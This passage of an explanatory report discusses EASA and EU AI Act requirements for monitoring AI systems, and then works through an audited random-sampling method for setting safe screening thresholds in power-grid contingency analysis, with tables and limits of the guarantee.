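EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month public consultation. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

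The first proposal was not yet final in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. That month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

EASA's conference paper keeps performance monitoring in its framework. It suggests that authorities ask developers how they detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and decide what audit access and test evidence they need. These suggestions largely overlap with EXP-05 and EXP-08, but are more general and have no pass mark.

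In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. SMIRK's fallback relied on a driver who could still brake. A system with no one on board needs a different fallback, so its monitor's errors may do more harm.

### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

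For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI and safety in road vehicles, published in December 2024. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. It also covers how components outside the vehicle can affect safety, including those that monitor vehicles in the field. An outline by the safety company exida (2025) lists separate clauses on deriving safety requirements, on safety analysis and on measures during operation. This structure suggests that manufacturers work out error limits for their own systems, as SMIRK's developers did.

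Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more general. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires measures against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs where appropriate. Systems that keep learning in service must limit feedback loops, which could apply to detectors that add their own mistakes to their reference data.

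The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly.

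Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Instead, the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's rules will therefore matter more to aircraft developers than Article 15.

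CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, has sections on events for monitoring a system after its release and on events that may indicate a substantial modification. A change to a safety threshold would probably fit both categories.

### Whether the rules should set a number

Neither Article 15 nor EASA's six monitoring objectives sets a numerical threshold or a maximum error rate. A single legal limit would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, because the right threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake and on the alternatives, as in the drone example.

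Without a number in the rules, however, the audit depends entirely on the developer's own target, and a developer may choose one that the system already meets. Article 15 helps a little by requiring providers to declare their accuracy, but it does not mention a monitor's miss rate. A provider could therefore truthfully declare 99% accuracy for a guarded model whose monitor misses most unfit inputs. Regulators could leave the number to the developer and still give auditors something definite to check by requiring a dated target for each type of error, along with the unit of sampling and the confidence level.

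### Random checks on a power grid

Random checks can also set the threshold while the system is running. Manoharan (2026) develops a way to do this for electricity grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. A grid has to withstand the loss of any single line. When a line fails, its power flows through the remaining lines and can overload one of them. Control rooms therefore simulate each possible outage, but simulating them all in full is too slow to repeat each time a controller considers a new setting.

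Engineers can estimate how the power would redistribute after each outage using a method that needs less computation. The danger score is the worst overload this method predicts. It is calculated from the known properties of the grid and measures predicted danger, whereas an unsupervised anomaly score measures unfamiliarity. But the guarantee of the audited method does not depend on what the score measures, so an anomaly score could be used instead. A score that ranked the cases badly would increase the computation required but would not make the method less safe.

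The method treats each setting of the grid as a separate window. In each window, it follows these steps:

1. Compute the danger score of every possible outage.
2. Draw a random sample of outages, without regard to whether they would cause an overload, and simulate each one in full. This sample is the audit.
3. Test candidate thresholds from the lowest upwards. For each, use the audited outages at or below it to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share that overload a line. Stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the chosen budget, as in the fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test, and keep the last one that passed.
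4. Simulate every remaining outage above that threshold, and trust the unaudited outages at or below it.

### One window in numbers

Suppose a window has 1,000 possible outages, and the operator audits 200 of them. The budget is 5%, with 90% confidence. The score is the predicted load on the worst-affected line, as a percentage of what the line can carry:

| Threshold | Outages at or below it | Audited | Overloads found | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
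|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 80 | 0 | 2.8% | Yes |
| 80% | 600 | 120 | 1 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 90% | 750 | 150 | 3 | 4.4% | Yes |
| 100% | 850 | 170 | 9 | 8.2% | No |

The threshold for this window is 90%. Of the 250 outages above it, the audit has already covered 50, so the operator simulates the other 200. Including the audit, the operator runs 400 full simulations instead of 1,000 and trusts the remaining 600 outages without a check.

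If the guarantee holds in this window, at most 37 of the 750 outages at or below the threshold cause an overload. The audit has already found three of these, so at most 34 of the 600 trusted outages (5.7%) cause one. Manoharan's general formula for the trusted group divides the budget by the unaudited share without subtracting the overloads already found, which gives 5%/0.8 = 6.25%.

A common screening rule is to skip every outage with no predicted overload. Here, that would set the threshold at 100%, and at that level the audit cannot rule out a rate of 8.2%.

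Suppose a new controller puts the grid under stress. The scores stay the same, but 20 of the 80 audited outages with the lowest scores cause an overload. Even the lowest threshold fails, so the operator has to simulate all 1,000 outages. This takes more computing time, but the operator misses no dangerous outage.

The guarantee holds under any shift between windows because it uses no past data. The random draw makes the audited outages representative of the others in the same window, but enough of them must fall below the lowest candidate threshold. At a 15% budget and 90% confidence, 15 outages without an overload are enough, while a 5% budget requires 45. Manoharan's version tries eight audit sizes and picks the one that takes the least work, and the correction for this choice raises the minimum at a 15% budget from 15 to 27.

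### How fixed and adaptive thresholds failed

Manoharan compared the audited method with simpler ones on three public power grid models: IEEE 118-bus, IEEE 300-bus and PEGASE. Most tests used a 15% budget and 90% confidence. A fixed threshold calibrated on past data stayed within the budget on IEEE 300-bus. On the other two grids, the share of skipped outages that caused an overload reached 50% to 86% as the load increased.

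Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each mistake, did better but still failed on those two grids. On PEGASE, it could not bring the share below about 50%. When that grid was under stress, the danger score predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that caused one. Any threshold that skips the lowest-scoring outages will then skip dangerous ones.

Adding a safety margin did not help either. On PEGASE, 33.5% of the outages skipped by the ordinary screening rule caused an overload, compared with 33.6% when a 10% margin was added. The share among all outages was 34%, so the rule was hardly better than skipping outages at random. Simulating only the outages with the highest scores, using as much computation as the audited method, reduced the share to 6.8%. But without an audit, an operator would not have known how many to simulate.

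### What the audited method saved

The audited method stayed within its 15% budget on all three grids. A stricter budget takes more simulations:

| Grid | Outages that cause an overload | Simulated in full, 15% budget | Simulated in full, 5% budget | Simulated in full, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 63% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| IEEE 300-bus | 4% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| PEGASE | 34% | 47% | 53% | 76% |

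At the 15% budget, the method saved 29% to 75% of the simulations, and at most 1.2% of the trusted outages caused an overload. At a 1% budget, which is closer to what a safety engineer might want, it saved nothing on two of the grids. Manoharan also gives a second figure, 23%, for the share of PEGASE outages simulated at the 15% budget. This cannot be right, because 34% of outages on that grid cause an overload and the method left almost none of them unchecked, so it must have simulated at least a third.

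At the 15% budget, the share of outages simulated is close to what it would be with a perfect danger score. With such a score, the operator would still simulate every dangerous outage and, because the audit covers at least 20% of each window, a fifth of the safe ones. That would be 70%, 23% and 47% of outages for the three grids. PEGASE's score was nearly useless under stress, so the reduction in simulations there probably came from the audit itself. If almost every outage is dangerous at some settings and almost none at others, a random sample is enough to tell which settings are dangerous.

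To test the confidence level, Manoharan randomly divided the simulated outages into windows of about 1,000 and repeated this with 40 random seeds. The guarantee allows the trusted outages to exceed the budget in up to 10% of windows. They exceeded it in 5.8% of 1,360 windows on IEEE 118-bus and in none on the other grids. The windows reuse the same outages, so they are not independent evidence about new grids, but the procedure does test the randomness of the audit, which is all the guarantee depends on.

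A second test used two real control policies on a heavily loaded version of the IEEE 300-bus system. The old policy shared the load in proportion, while the new one minimised cost and ignored possible outages. Switching policies raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. A fixed threshold from the old policy let through 16.6%, slightly over the budget. The audited method let through 4.3%, but it had to simulate 84% of the outages, so the share it could skip fell to 16%.

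### Limits of the guarantee

The budget limits the share of skipped outages that are dangerous, which differs from the miss rate, the share of dangerous outages that are skipped. On IEEE 300-bus, only 4% of outages cause an overload, so an operator who simulated nothing would meet a 15% budget on average while missing every dangerous outage. The method did far better, but the guarantee did not require this. Manoharan suggests that operators always simulate the outages with the worst consequences, whatever their scores.

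The 90% confidence applies to each window separately. A grid with a new window every five minutes has 288 a day, and on average up to 29 could exceed the budget. An operator can make the guarantee cover the whole day by dividing the permitted 10% by 288. At a 15% budget, the minimum audit then rises from 15 to 50 outages, all without an overload.

In this work, the full simulation covers only overheated lines, not voltage problems, and it leaves out failures that split the grid. EASA's conference paper gives a rule of thumb for when a tool needs separate approval. It may not need it if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but it does if they rely on its outputs without such a check. The 600 trusted outages in the example are accepted without that check, so an authority would still have to examine the method.

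### Which systems have a trusted check in time

The method works because a grid operator can get a trusted answer quickly. On IEEE 300-bus, one full simulation takes about 12 milliseconds. Simulating all 268 outages takes about three seconds, and the audited method cuts this to 0.8. Other systems covered so far differ greatly in this respect:

| System | Possible trusted check | Available before the decision? |
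|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Full simulation of the outage | Yes |
| Factory inspection | Measuring or dismantling the item | Yes, if the factory holds the batch |
| Tissue images | A pathologist's own reading | Yes, if the report can wait |
| Solar power plant | An expert's view of the infrared image | Sometimes, with a new image every one to five minutes |
| Runway detection | The aircraft's recorded position | No, only after the landing |
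| Emergency braking | A person's label for the recorded image | No |

A factory could use the method almost unchanged. Each batch would be a window, and the inspector would measure a random sample of items before the batch ships, then use an anomaly score to choose which of the other items to measure. The method would also help with the new products for which Thai and Nguyen could not certify a threshold, since the audit needs no data from other products.

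Being slower does not by itself make a model a trusted check. An audit that relied on the drone's language model would count about one in nine dangerous cases as harmless, so the upper bound would be too low.

### What delayed and human labels can replace

Nobody can audit an emergency-braking system's current window of inputs before the system has to act, but a manufacturer could collect images from a fleet of cars and have people label a random sample every evening. If 299 randomly chosen accepted images are all fit, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of that day's accepted images were unfit.

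This result applies to the next day only if the two days are similar, so the manufacturer again has to make the kind of assumption that the random audit removed. Assuming that Tuesday resembles Monday is much weaker, though, than assuming that January resembles the summer when the team collected the reference set. If snow falls overnight, the cars will use the old threshold for a day before the labels show a problem. Daily labels can limit how long a bad threshold stays in use, but they can't change decisions the cars have already made.

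Because the sample is random, these labels can also supply the unbiased feedback that adaptive methods need.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and some questions are hard to answer from a recording. If the lens was muddy and the road was empty, for example, the reviewer has to judge whether a pedestrian would have been visible. If reviewers overlook half of the unfit images, a sample of 299 with none marked as unfit limits the true share of unfit images to about 2%, not 1%. The manufacturer can estimate how often reviewers overlook unfit images by mixing known examples into their work, but the estimate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.
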